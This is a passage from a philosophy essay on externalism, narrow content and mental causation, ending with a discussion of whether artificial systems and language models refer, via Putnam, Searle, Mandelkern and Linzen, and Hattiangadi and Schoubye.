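A soprano's high note may shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would break just the same if she sang nonsense at that pitch. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes this example from Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. If beliefs move people only the way the note breaks the glass, the meaning of those beliefs makes no difference to what people do. Dretske thought we could reject at the outset any theory of meaning with this result.

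Externalism seems to imply that a mental state's content makes no difference to what the state causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains why with an example adapted from Fodor. A coin is a quarter only if a United States mint made it, so being a quarter depends on the coin's history. But a vending machine responds only to the coin's intrinsic features, so a good enough counterfeit works just as well. Similarly, if a brain state's content depends on its history, the rest of the body seems to respond only to the state's intrinsic features and not to its content.

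In 1987 Fodor turned this worry into an argument for narrow content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Mental states cause behaviour because of the content they have.
2. A thing's causal powers, meaning what it is able to bring about, depend only on its intrinsic properties. Exact duplicates therefore have the same causal powers.
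3. Exact duplicates can differ in broad content.
4. So mental states must have another kind of content, which duplicates share and which explains what they do.

The second premise is the controversial one. One reason to believe it is that causes act locally. The kitchen window can affect what the woman does on the bus only through some trace it has left in her. Another is that we compare powers in the same surroundings. An astronaut on the Moon can lift a hundred-kilogram weight that someone on Earth cannot, but this doesn't make the astronaut stronger. Similarly, Oscar gets water when he turns on a tap and his counterpart on Twin Earth gets XYZ, but if they swapped planets, each would get what the other used to get.

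Burge accepts that causes act locally but denies that this settles how we should classify them. He thinks we usually identify a thing's causal powers relative to its normal surroundings. Physiologists would distinguish a heart from a similar organ that pumps waste, even if a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other. This shows that a science may have good reasons to classify things by their relations. An internalist can still reply that their different functions don't explain how either organ squeezes.

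Fodor later weakened the second premise. He allowed that some relational properties, such as being a planet, affect a thing's causal powers, while others, such as being in a universe where a certain coin landed heads, do not. His test was, roughly, that a relational property is irrelevant to any effect it is logically connected to, and he argued that broad content failed this test. By 1995 he no longer thought narrow content was important for psychology, though the argument doesn't depend on his believing it.

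### Stich's replica

Stich (1978), in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, used similar reasoning to reach a more radical conclusion. He imagined a technology for copying people atom for atom, and proposed that psychologists should explain behaviour using only properties that a person shares with any such replica. He called this the principle of psychological autonomy. It requires the properties that explain behaviour to supervene on a person's current, internal physical properties, which means that two people with the same current, internal physical properties must also share the properties that explain behaviour.

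The principle excludes some familiar mental states. A man may remember seeing the Watergate hearings on television, while his new replica only seems to remember them. Stich divides remembering into a purely psychological part, which the replica shares, and a relation to the past, which makes no difference to what either man does. He treats knowledge the same way. A student who writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number would have written the same thing even if the person who told him had only been guessing.

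Stich argues that he and his replica often have different beliefs. He assumes that two beliefs are of different types if one is true and the other is false. Stich believes that he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem, and he has. His replica also says "Yes, I have" when asked, but he has never tasted any wine, so his belief is false. The two men therefore have different beliefs, although they share every property that could explain their answers, so having that belief cannot explain what either of them says. Stich concludes that if we accept the principle of autonomy, a large number of ordinary beliefs have no place in a scientific explanation of behaviour.

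Fodor inferred that beliefs must have a second kind of content, whereas Stich questioned whether psychologists should explain behaviour by beliefs at all. The wine example does not force us to choose between these conclusions, because the extra premise is doubtful for beliefs about oneself. If two people each think "I am next in the queue" and only one of them is right, they still think the same thing in an obvious sense, and this is why they both step forward. But if Burge is right that "water" does not work like "I", we cannot give the same answer for Oscar and his counterpart.

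### What duplicates could share

Oscar and his counterpart both think something they would express as "Water is wet". One suggestion is that the content they share is a description, such as "the colourless, odourless liquid that fills the lakes around here is wet". Because of the words "around here", the description picks out H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. However, the content of "liquid" and "lake" may also be broad. If so, we would have to replace these words with further descriptions, and it is not clear that we would ever reach words whose content is entirely narrow.

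Ned Block suggested that they share a conceptual role, the part a thought plays in reasoning and decision. This account works best for logical words. If someone who believes P and believes Q tends to believe P\*Q, and someone who believes P\*Q tends to believe P and to believe Q, it is reasonable to interpret "\*" as "and". It is much less clear how a pattern of inferences could make a thought be about a liquid. Block himself asked whether narrow content of this kind is really content, since a conceptual role does not specify what would make a thought true.

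Fodor proposed instead that narrow content is whatever turns surroundings into broad content. If *n* is the narrow content that Oscar and his counterpart share, then

*n*(Earth) = H₂O is wet, and *n*(Twin Earth) = XYZ is wet.

The relevant surroundings are those in which the thinker acquired the thought, so moving Oscar to Twin Earth overnight would not change what he believes. This proposal fits the cases well, but it gives externalists much of what they want. *n* becomes a thought about a particular liquid only when we add the thinker's history, and on its own it does not represent anything as being wet.

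Critics suspect that narrow content was invented to save the argument. They compare it to claiming that a quarter and a perfect counterfeit must share a "narrow value" because a vending machine accepts both. The coins share a physical make-up, which is very different from being worth twenty-five cents.

But narrow content might be useful for describing how people reason. Saul Kripke imagined a Frenchman, Pierre, who grows up saying "Londres est jolie" and believing it. He later moves to London, learns English without translating from French, and comes to say and believe "London is not pretty". He never realises that Londres and London are the same city. The broad contents of his two beliefs contradict each other, yet he has not reasoned badly. A natural response is that their narrow contents don't conflict. Robert Stalnaker agrees that we need to describe the world as Pierre takes it to be,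 but argues that this description could still depend on Pierre's causal and social relations.

Gabriel Segal goes further and holds that ordinary content is already narrow. He points out that people have concepts of ghosts, witches and phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. None of these exist, so nothing of the relevant kind in people's surroundings can determine what the concepts mean. Yet someone may stay out of a house because of a belief about ghosts, and would reason and act in the same way if ghosts were real. Segal suspects that the content that explains behaviour is narrow in the case of water too. A causal theorist can reply that the idea of a ghost, like that of a unicorn, combines ideas that have causes of their own, but must then find suitable parts for every such concept.

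### Why the brain is wired as it is

Dretske agreed with internalists that a brain state moves the body only because of its intrinsic properties, but he thought this left something to explain. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske (2004) distinguishes between triggering causes, which come just before an effect and start it, and structuring causes, which make the trigger have that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and the program are why moving the mouse has this effect.

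In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) illustrate the distinction with a garage door that opens by itself on a warm afternoon. The warmth bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. This explains how the door opened but not why anyone connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke.

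Dretske argued that learning can connect parts of an animal in a similar way, without an engineer. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. Some state of its brain, C, regularly occurs when the light is on. At first C has no effect on the rat's paw, but after enough rewards it makes the rat press the lever. C has come to control the paw because it indicates the light, and Dretske holds that this gives C the function of indicating the light, so that C represents it. He also says that the rat's behaviour is the whole process in which C causes the paw to move, rather than the movement alone. So the facts that give C its meaning help to explain the rat's behaviour.

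On this view, an accidental replica of the trained rat would press the lever in the same way, but the explanation of why C moved its paw would be different. *It Is What You Think* (Lalor, 1997) applies the same idea to two women whose bodies move identically, one fleeing a charging rhino and the other trying to win an Olympic race. What each woman is doing depends partly on the history of the states that move her.

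Internalists object that the same problem arises during training. A series of events inside the rat strengthens the link between C and the paw, and these events would have strengthened it whatever had caused C. A defender of Dretske can reply that if C had not regularly occurred with the light, pressing the lever when C occurred would not have regularly brought food, and the link would not have formed. This is a good answer for someone who thinks that one thing is causally relevant to another if the second would not have happened without the first.

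It is harder to explain how meaning makes a difference at the moment of action. Figdor's *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a common complaint that Dretske explained why a *type* of state causes a *type* of movement, but not what meaning contributes each time someone acts. For example, when a pupil raises her hand to get the teacher's attention, the relevant parts of her brain are already connected. Figdor thinks Dretske's account can be extended to single acts.

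People also do things they have never learned to do. If the woman on the bus has never got off early to shut a window before, no reward can have connected this belief with this action. In *How Reasons Explain Behaviour*, Dretske (1996) responds to an objection of this kind by pointing to a chapter of his 1988 book in which he tried to extend the account to new behaviour. Lockery and Stich accept that his account fits what is known about how animals learn by reward and association, but conclude that it misses necessary features of human thought.

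Colin Allen offers another way to connect a single state with the history of its type. A forged twenty-dollar bill buys as much as a genuine one, but arguably only because most bills are genuine. Likewise, a brain state without content might still have the usual effects of its type, but only because other states of that type have content. Lalor, who reports this argument, doubts that it covers most beliefs and desires. But it shows why the success of one counterfeit, or of Swampman, does not prove that meaning is irrelevant in general.

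*Dretske and the causality of reasons* rejects the assumption that reasons have to be causes. Dretske compared a duke who stands up because the queen has entered with a thermostat that turns on a furnace because the room has cooled. The article points out that the Dutch word *omdat* ("because") fits both cases, but the related word *doordat* fits only the thermostat and *aangezien* only the duke. This shows that we explain people and thermostats differently, but the duke's reason may still affect what he does. If he also wanted to stretch his legs, we need a way to say which reason he stood up for, and the obvious answer is the one that caused him to stand.

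### Reaching for water

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit distinguish the properties that produce an effect from those that explain it at a higher level. Suppose boiling water cracks a sealed flask. Particular molecules hit the glass and break it, but the water's temperature also explains the crack, since in water that hot, some molecules or other were likely to hit the glass hard enough. The temperature adds no force beyond that of the molecules, so Jackson and Pettit call it causally relevant and call only the molecules' properties causally efficacious.

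Content could be relevant in the same way. Many different patterns of nerve activity could take the woman home, depending on whether she walks, takes another bus or asks for a lift. In each case, we can explain why she gets there by saying that she believes her window is open and wants it shut. Some philosophers find this kind of relevance too weak, because the nerve activity still produces all her behaviour. Also, the motion of water's molecules fixes its temperature, but externalists think two brains in exactly the same state can have different broad contents. An internalist can therefore say that the explanation works because of whatever content the two brains share.

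Another reply is that duplicates may not behave alike. Suppose Lilian believes that the glass in front of her contains water, and reaches for it. A physiologist can explain why her arm moved forward without mentioning water. But reaching for water is a relation between Lilian and water, so it is not surprising that the explanation of why she did it is relational too. Her duplicate on Twin Earth would move her arm the same way, but she would be reaching for XYZ.

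This reply is right about how we describe behaviour. But an action counts as trying to get water partly because it comes from a belief and a desire about water. The connection between the action and that belief and desire is therefore logical, and Fodor meant his test to exclude such connections. Similarly, saying that sunburn comes from the sun doesn't explain what makes skin burn, because being caused by the sun is part of what "sunburn" means.

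Lalor argues that the surroundings do more than supply a description. He imagines Theo, who wants briquets for his grill, although he couldn't recognise one and doesn't know what they are made of. Theo looks up a dealer in the phone book and buys what the dealer says are briquets. If people around him used the word for something else, the same movements would have brought him something else. Lalor concludes that the causal powers of Theo's desire depend partly on the phone book and the dealer, and that the second premise of Fodor's argument is therefore false.

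An internalist can answer with the astronaut example. If we put Theo's duplicate in Theo's town, he will come home with briquets too, so the difference seems to be in the town and not in the desire. But Lalor is right that a list of Theo's movements would miss what phoning, walking and asking a neighbour have in common, which is that each would get him briquets. Broad content helps explain this kind of regularity, even if it adds nothing to the force that moves his legs.

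### Content that belongs to experience

Many philosophers in the second half of the twentieth century thought that aboutness and feeling were separate. They thought a belief could be about something without feeling like anything, and a pain could feel like something without being about anything. Terence Horgan and John Tienson rejected this separation in 2002, and Brian Loar defended a related view. They believed that some mental states have content simply because of their phenomenal character, or what it is like to be in them. This is called phenomenal intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes a family of such views. According to most of these views, all other aboutness derives at least partly from phenomenal intentionality.

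Horgan and Tienson's argument for internalism has two premises:

1. There is content throughout mental life that depends only on what a person's experience is like.
2. What a person's experience is like depends only on what is inside that person.
3. So there is content throughout mental life that depends only on what is inside the person.

To support the first premise, they describe seeing a red pen on a table with a chair behind it. The red appears as the colour of an object, at a certain distance, in a room with walls and a floor. It seems impossible to have exactly this experience without it seeming that there is a red thing over there. Charles Siewert adds that such an experience can be accurate or inaccurate without anyone interpreting it. If it looks to someone as if there is an X-shaped thing in front of them, the experience is accurate if there is one and inaccurate otherwise. Experience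 would then be capable of error, unlike tree rings and salt.

Horgan and Tienson then try to extend their argument from perception to thought. Two people whose experiences have been the same all their lives share the contents of their perceptions and the feelings of accepting or rejecting those contents. Horgan and Tienson infer that the two people have the same beliefs about what they perceive, and so share many of their other beliefs. This requires thinking to have a phenomenal character too. To support this, they use the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which may be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. The words sound the same in one's head on both readings, but Horgan and Tienson say that understanding them feels different.

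This view conflicts with Putnam's claim that the man with the Japanese speech in his head refers to nothing, even if he has a feeling of understanding. Horgan and Tienson can reply that the man does not have a Japanese speaker's experience. On their view, understanding a speech about trees would be a different experience from understanding one about taxes, and a general feeling of understanding is not the same as either.

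Critics answer that mental images could explain the difference. One reading of the sentence about relatives might bring to mind a long drive, and the other a crowded sofa. Wilson, in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, raises problems for both Horgan and Tienson's view and Loar's. Testing this on himself, he had the thought that George Bush was president and noticed images and sounds from a televised speech. After a short break he had the same thought and noticed nothing distinctive. If he is right, a thought can keep its content when its phenomenal character changes. Some defenders can accept this, because they hold that different experiences could provide the same content. But they still need to find something in the second experience that makes it about Bush.

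Uriah Kriegel's argument starts from things that don't exist. He finds each of these claims plausible, but they cannot all be true:

- People can represent things that do not exist, such as Bigfoot.
- Nobody can stand in a relation to something that does not exist.
- Representing something consists in standing in a relation to it.

Kriegel rejects the last claim. He says that to represent Bigfoot is to be in a certain state, which we might call representing "Bigfoot-wise", and suggests that its phenomenal character makes it that state. Late in his career, Brentano similarly doubted whether thinking is strictly a relation. Kriegel's view easily accounts for the woman who fears a burglar who isn't there, but it less easily explains how thoughts connect with things that do exist. Walter Ott doubts that most theories of phenomenal intentionality explain this connection.

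### Vats and Swampman again

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality use another brain in a vat to support the premise that experience depends only on what is inside a person. In their example, aliens build an exact duplicate of a woman's brain and connect it to a computer that gives it the same stimulation hers receives. If she is lying on a beach with an iced coffee, it seems natural to say that the duplicate has experiences just like hers and also believes that it is on a beach, although its belief is false and hers is true.

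By contrast, Putnam's view implies that the brain has no thoughts about beaches, and Davidson's implies that most of its beliefs are true and are about the computer. Wilson objects that intuitions about such brains already depend on a theory, so opponents are unlikely to share them. Some philosophers also deny that experience is internal. They hold that what it is like to see red depends partly on the surroundings, so the brain in the vat might have quite different experiences from the woman's, or none.

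If experience depends only on what is inside the body, Swampman has Davidson's experiences as soon as he appears. He is right that there are trees around him, but wrong when he thinks he recognises Davidson's friends. On this view, his experiences can be about something without his having any history. This fits the common reaction that Swampman obviously has thoughts.

But this result depends on a physical duplicate also having the same experiences. Dualists about experience think it is something over and above the physical. On their view, a physically perfect replica could experience nothing, and it would then lack any content that belongs to experience. They could accept the first half of the argument, that a physical state by itself is about nothing. They would reject the second half, because they think the replica lacks experience, not a causal history.

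One argument for phenomenal intentionality leads towards this position. Whenever someone sees a rabbit, they also see a collection of undetached rabbit parts, so causes alone do not seem to determine which of these a thought is about. The frog's firings raised a similar problem. Some defenders say that only experience determines what the thought is about, and that no physical facts could. Adam Pautz points out that if they are right, experience cannot be physical. Physicalists who like the idea of phenomenal intentionality therefore need a different argument for it.

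### Beliefs nobody is thinking about

While the woman on the bus reads her newspaper, she still believes her window is open, without having any experience of believing it. Galen Strawson and Angela Mendelovici conclude that such a belief is not strictly about anything, and that the woman is only disposed to have conscious thoughts about the window. John Searle says instead that the belief is about the window because she is disposed to have such thoughts, and Loar appeals more broadly to connections between unconscious states and experiences.

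Behaviour poses a problem for Searle's proposal. Christopher Peacocke describes someone who sincerely thinks non-sexist thoughts whenever the subject comes up, but regularly treats women as inferior. We would naturally say that this person has sexist beliefs, even though they never become conscious. This suggests that behaviour helps to determine what someone believes, as Lewis and Armstrong held.

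Kriegel holds that an unconscious state has a certain content if a perfectly rational interpreter who knew all the other facts would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. The state's aboutness then derives from the interpreter's own conscious thoughts, much as the aboutness of a sentence derives from its users. But the interpreter needs evidence for the ascription. For an unconscious belief, this evidence would presumably include what usually causes the belief and what it leads the person to do, so causal context would still help to determine its content.

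### Thoughts about one person and not another

Suppose Alice on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth each have a brother called Bob. Their experiences are exactly alike, and each thinks "Bob is happy". If Alice's brother is happy and her counterpart's brother is not, Alice's thought is true and her counterpart's is false. So experience alone does not seem to determine which man each is thinking about.

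Loar accepts this. He says that an experience *purports* to refer to something and that this directedness is internal, but that external relations determine what the experience actually refers to and what would make a thought true. The internal content helps determine which relations count. On a two-content version of this view, the women's thoughts share a narrow content, roughly that a person with certain Bob-like characteristics is happy, but their broad contents concern different men. Katalin Farkas thinks Loar concedes too much to externalism. She and Kriegel say that the women's thoughts have only one content, which they share and which is true or false relative to a context. In Alice's context, it is true if her own brother is happy.

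These views differ about what to call content, but on both, Alice's surroundings help determine whose happiness would make her thought true. Likewise, the woman's surroundings help determine which window has to be open for her belief about her kitchen window to be true. Farkas can still say that causes do not supply the content itself, but not that what is inside the woman is enough, without a context, to settle which window that is.

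One can also agree that experience is internal but deny that it has content by itself. Mendelovici (2023), in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, attributes this view to David Papineau, who defends teleosemantics. Papineau holds that sensory experiences are intrinsic states of people that happen to correlate with things in the world, and that being conscious is not enough to make them true or false. He can therefore accept that Swampman and a brain in a vat have experiences just like ours without accepting that these experiences represent anything. Against this view, defenders of phenomenal intentionality have to rely on Siewert's claim that an experience of an X shape is accurate or inaccurate solely because of what it is like.

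### Whether causal theories have made progress

In *Facing up to the problem of intentionality*, Mendelovici and Bourget (2023) argue that causal and other naturalistic theories have made little progress in explaining aboutness. They distinguish a "hard" problem from several "easy" ones. The hard problem is to explain the aboutness that people notice in everyday cases, such as thinking that 2 + 2 = 4 or seeing a blue cup. One of the easy problems is to explain what brain scientists mean when they say that nerve cells represent something. To solve the hard problem, a theorist has to show that the theory's proposed ingredients are enough to produce aboutness and that it gives the right contents in ordinary cases. Mendelovici and Bourget think existing theories fail for colour experience. Woodward similarly objects that causal relations alone cannot make one thing be about another.

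In *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, Piccinini replies that phenomenal intentionality is a "nonstarter" as a general account because so much aboutness is unconscious. He recommends explaining unconscious representation first and bringing in consciousness when it is needed. As examples of progress, he cites work arguing that scientists can observe neural representations and not just posit them. He also cites his own accounts of how creatures acquire representations through learning and how people deliberately represent things that don't exist. In the second account, the brain recombines representations it already has and tracks how far the result departs from its background model of the world. Piccinini sees no separate problem of whether the ingredients are enough for aboutness, because whatever explains aboutness must be enough for it.

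Mendelovici replied to Piccinini in the comments below his post. She agreed that an explanation of aboutness must be sufficient for it, but said this does not show that his theory explains it. She was willing to let theories like his explain the representations that brain science studies. But she worried that conscious thoughts might have a quite different feature, which a theory of unconscious representation would not address. Piccinini accepted that explaining conscious aboutness would involve explaining consciousness, but thought it unfair to dismiss progress on the features that conscious and unconscious states share, such as being directed at things that are false or do not exist.

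Piccinini is right that these features matter. Brentano pointed out that the objects of thought need not exist, and much of the work on frogs was an attempt to explain error. But Mendelovici's question remains, because someone could accept a causal theory's account of when a frog's signal is false and still ask why the signal is about anything at all.

The same question applies to experience. Some defenders of phenomenal intentionality think aboutness arises from experiences that are not themselves about anything, and they have to explain how, just as Woodward demands of causal theorists. Others say that having a certain experience is the same as representing a certain thing, and many of them do not claim to explain aboutness in more basic terms. They can argue that no one could conceivably have a reddish experience without representing redness. If that is true, it is a reason to think experience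 is enough for aboutness, but it doesn't explain why, and Putnam could still call the connection magical.

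## Whether artificial systems have the right links to the world

People have experiences as well as a causal history, so it is hard to tell which gives their thoughts content. A machine that talks about apples may have no experiences, and its causal links to apples may be very different from ours. Putnam discussed such a machine in his 1981 book, shortly after discussing the ant that traces a line in the sand.

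Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine thinks by having a person exchange typed messages with it and try to tell it from a human. Putnam asked whether a similar test could show that a machine's words refer to things. He imagined a machine that passes the test easily and chats about apples, fields and steeples as well as anyone, but has no eyes, ears or limbs, and a program that makes no provision for adding them.

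According to Putnam, a person needs two kinds of rule to connect talk about apples with experience and action. Entry rules lead from experience to words, as when someone sees an apple and says "I see an apple". Exit rules lead from words to actions other than speaking, as when someone decides "I am going to buy some apples" and walks to the shop. The machine has only rules that lead from sentences to other sentences. Putnam concluded that its conversation resembles talk about apples only in the way that the ant's line resembles Churchill.

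Putnam noticed one difference between the ant and the machine. The ant would have left the same line if Churchill had never lived, but programmers who had never come across apples would presumably not have written this program. The machine's word "apple" is therefore causally linked to apples through the programmers. Putnam thought this link was too weak, because the machine would go on producing the same kind of conversation if every apple ceased to exist.

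If every elm in the world died last night, a machine trained on text would still produce sentences about elms this morning, but so would people who had not heard the news. This alone is therefore not a convincing reason to deny that the machine's words are about elms. The machine differs from people in that it could learn of the loss only from more sentences, whereas they can go and look, or ask somebody who has. Whether this difference matters depends on whether a speaker's words can be about elms if the speaker relies entirely on other people's observations of them.

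### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argues that no program could give a computer understanding. He imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching some of the symbols with others. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back symbols that, unknown to him, are excellent answers. He understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same program would do nothing more than he does. In a later article, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle argues more generally that programs consist of formal operations on symbols, which cannot determine what the symbols mean because the same system of symbols has infinitely many possible interpretations.

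The "robot reply" to Searle's Chinese room argument holds that the room lacks understanding only because it lacks links to the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the reply appeals to causal relations between symbols and the things they apply to. If the computer were inside a robot that had a television camera and could walk about, its symbols would have such relations. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out work the motors, but he doesn't know this and goes on following the rules. Lee's *The Robot Reply* quotes Searle's conclusion that "the robot has no intentional states at all".

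Putnam and Searle both deny that a conversing machine refers to apples. Putnam's reason is that the machine lacks entry and exit rules, so he leaves open that a machine with senses and limbs might refer to them. Searle argues that even a camera and motors would only give the program more symbols to handle.

Searle is right that someone handling a camera's signals can't tell from the signals alone what they mean. But the same is true of a nerve cell in the visual system of the woman on the bus, since nothing in the impulses it receives marks them as coming from a window. She understands windows even though no single cell in her brain does. Similarly, Searle's ignorance inside the robot shows only that one part of the robot does not understand Chinese. He thinks that brains have the causal powers to produce minds and programs don't, but the robot case does not support this further claim.

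Searle's robot example tests for understanding, which requires more than being about something. According to the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Neander, when a frog's detector fires, the firing is about something in front of the frog, though nothing in the frog needs to understand it. Someone who holds such a theory can agree that Searle, inside the robot, understands no Chinese, and still say that a symbol the camera sends whenever an apple appears might be about apples.

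### Words that already have a history

Today's language models are much more like Putnam's machine than anything that existed in 1981. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how they work. A model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It uses these vectors to calculate how probable each possible next token is. During training, an automatic procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that token more probable.

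In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text could not learn what words mean. They imagined two castaways on separate islands who send each other messages by telegraph, and a clever octopus that taps the cable. The octopus has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Bender and Koller thought it would give itself away when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current models often give plausible answers to such questions. They therefore suppose that the castaways never notice, and ask whether the octopus's signals would mean anything even then.

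Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the octopus's lack of contact with coconuts may not matter. They compare some ants, whose tracks happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", with a student called Luke, who sends the same sentence in a text message. It was Gödel who proved this, but Luke has just read the sentence in a short article and has never otherwise heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The ants have said nothing. Luke has said something false about Peano, although his only real belief about Peano is wrong and he could not tell Peano from Gödel. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

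1. Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. His own beliefs, experiences and abilities do not connect him with the man.
2. A model's training text consists of words that have such a history, not of bare shapes.
3. So if a model belongs to the community in the way Luke does, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though it has never had any contact with him.

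Mandelkern and Linzen treat the fact that models converse in ordinary ways as evidence that they belong to the community, though they do not claim to have proved it. They also consider the suggestion that members must be able to draw the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". They reply that a language model should be able to meet this requirement, since connections between words are what it learns.

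The argument draws on Putnam's point about relying on experts to distinguish elms from beeches. But Putnam had seen trees and could point to one or plant one. He depended on others only for the difference between two words, while a text-only model depends on others for every word it has. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a person, Izzy, who also learns words only from text. He has lived from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that Izzy's words refer.

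If we do say so, however, it may be because Izzy is human. He presumably wants to get out, and his message is an attempt to do so. The example suggests that a speaker can depend on others for all contact with the things that words refer to, but it doesn't suggest that text is all a speaker needs.

Mandelkern and Linzen also ask only whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself does. If they are right, the sentence about Peano has at least the derived intentionality of a sentence in a book. It would not follow that any state inside the model is about Peano in its own right.

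### The main source of a name

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that philosophers have built theories of reference around human beings and should remove whatever is specific to humans. They propose that a system can denote whatever object is the dominant causal source of a set of information in its training input. This principle, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), does not mention communities.

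Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 sentences with the name "Peano". Of these, 950 trace back to Peano's life and work, and 50 to Gödel's, because their writers confused the two men. Peano is the dominant source, so the model's word denotes him, and the 50 sentences are false. The name therefore doesn't mean "Peano or Gödel", whereas the frog's firing seemed to mean "fly or pellet".

The principle relies on proportions, which caused trouble in the frog's case. If the confusion spread until 950 of the sentences came from Gödel, the name would denote Gödel, so a mistake would stop being a mistake once it was common enough. This is less absurd for a name than for a frog, since names do sometimes change bearers when enough people get them wrong.

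Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many names have no dominant source. They say that a model has just one vector for "Muhammad", a name shared by millions of people. Either the vector has no dominant source and denotes nobody, or it denotes somebody famous, such as the boxer Muhammad Ali. If it denotes Ali, the model would be referring to him even when it told another Muhammad his credit score.

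This objection leaves out how much a model's vectors depend on context. A token starts with the same vector wherever it occurs, but the model then changes that vector based on the surrounding text. Rhee (2026) notes in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that models can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee thinks it is a mistake to picture reference as a hook that joins one word to one thing. We judge whether other people are referring to Paris by how they use the word throughout a conversation, including the distinctions they draw and the corrections they accept. Rhee calls this pattern of descriptions, inferences and uses a "referential profile", and argues that training turns the traces these profiles leave in text into numerical relations inside the model.

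Rhee's account explains how a model might select one of several Muhammads, which a bare causal chain from word to bearer does not. But a profile cannot replace the chain. In 1750 the people of Earth and Twin Earth used "water" in the same pattern, drew the same inferences and accepted the same corrections, yet Putnam holds that they referred to different liquids. Rhee does not dispute this, and on Rhee's account a model's reference would still derive from what people have done in the world and then written about.

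### Whether reference needs intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a more general argument that a model's outputs mean nothing:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. So their outputs have no meaning.

The argument for the first premise uses ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something caught in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners think she means the cricket bat, but they are wrong, and what she said is false. Her intention seems to settle what "bat" meant. Speakers who rely on others for a word's meaning still need intentions, because they have to intend to use the word as others do. The philosopher Saul Kripke remarked that if he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives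 it to his pet aardvark, he is no longer using it to refer to the emperor.

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some intention of this kind may be necessary, but think it must be very slight, since small children use names successfully without any idea of a linguistic community. They leave open whether models can have such an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention can be slight. On their view, Sita intends to talk about the animal if her concept of the animal makes her say "bat", even if she can't explain this.

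They then argue that nothing in a model could fill this role. Tokens are often fragments such as "ee", which designers choose for efficiency rather than meaning. The same kind of model can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks them as representing words rather than, say, a fish's brain activity. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens. A model also picks each token partly at random, so it may give inconsistent answers to the same question.

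These points are not equally strong. The randomness is limited, and people are inconsistent too. It doesn't matter much that some tokens have no meaning, because words are made of letters that have none either. The point about the fish is true and important, but it applies the first half of the argument about physical states to a computer. It shows that the calculations alone do not determine what they are about. Someone who thinks that history determines what they are about will agree, and will add that this model's vectors came from English text and not from a fish.

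The claim that training rewards only prediction is the most serious of the four, and Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute it. One could also reply to the claim about Sita. If a model has different internal states when it writes about caves and about cricket, and these states lead to different sentences, then something in the model distinguishes the two kinds of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to show that this is not enough for the minimal kind of intention they describe.

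Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a model's output to an ant's trail that spells out a sentence about a bat. They say that readers pretend a competent speaker produced the output, and can learn from it because the most helpful interpretation is often true. On this view, the outputs have only as-if intentionality. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest instead that outputs have derived meaning, as a photocopy of *Silent Spring* does even though the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy has meaning only because it preserves the meaning of the original. Lederman and Mahowald think that models preserve something similar, because they are sensitive to whether people can understand a text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models are sensitive only to features that tend to accompany intelligibility, such as statistical patterns.

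They support this with a thought experiment in which the people who wrote the training text spoke English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If the text had the same statistical patterns, the model would have had the same parameters and produced the same outputs. They conclude that the model is not sensitive to meaning. But Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth also say the same things for the same internal reasons, and externalists think their words can still have different meanings. It is also hard to see why people who meant something wildly different would have written the same text, because what people write depends partly on what happens around them.

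### Why correlation is not enough

Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a further objection to Cappelen and Dever, which does not depend on intentions. Everything has causes, but not every effect represents its cause. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises a similar problem for engineers who infer what a model represents from correlations.

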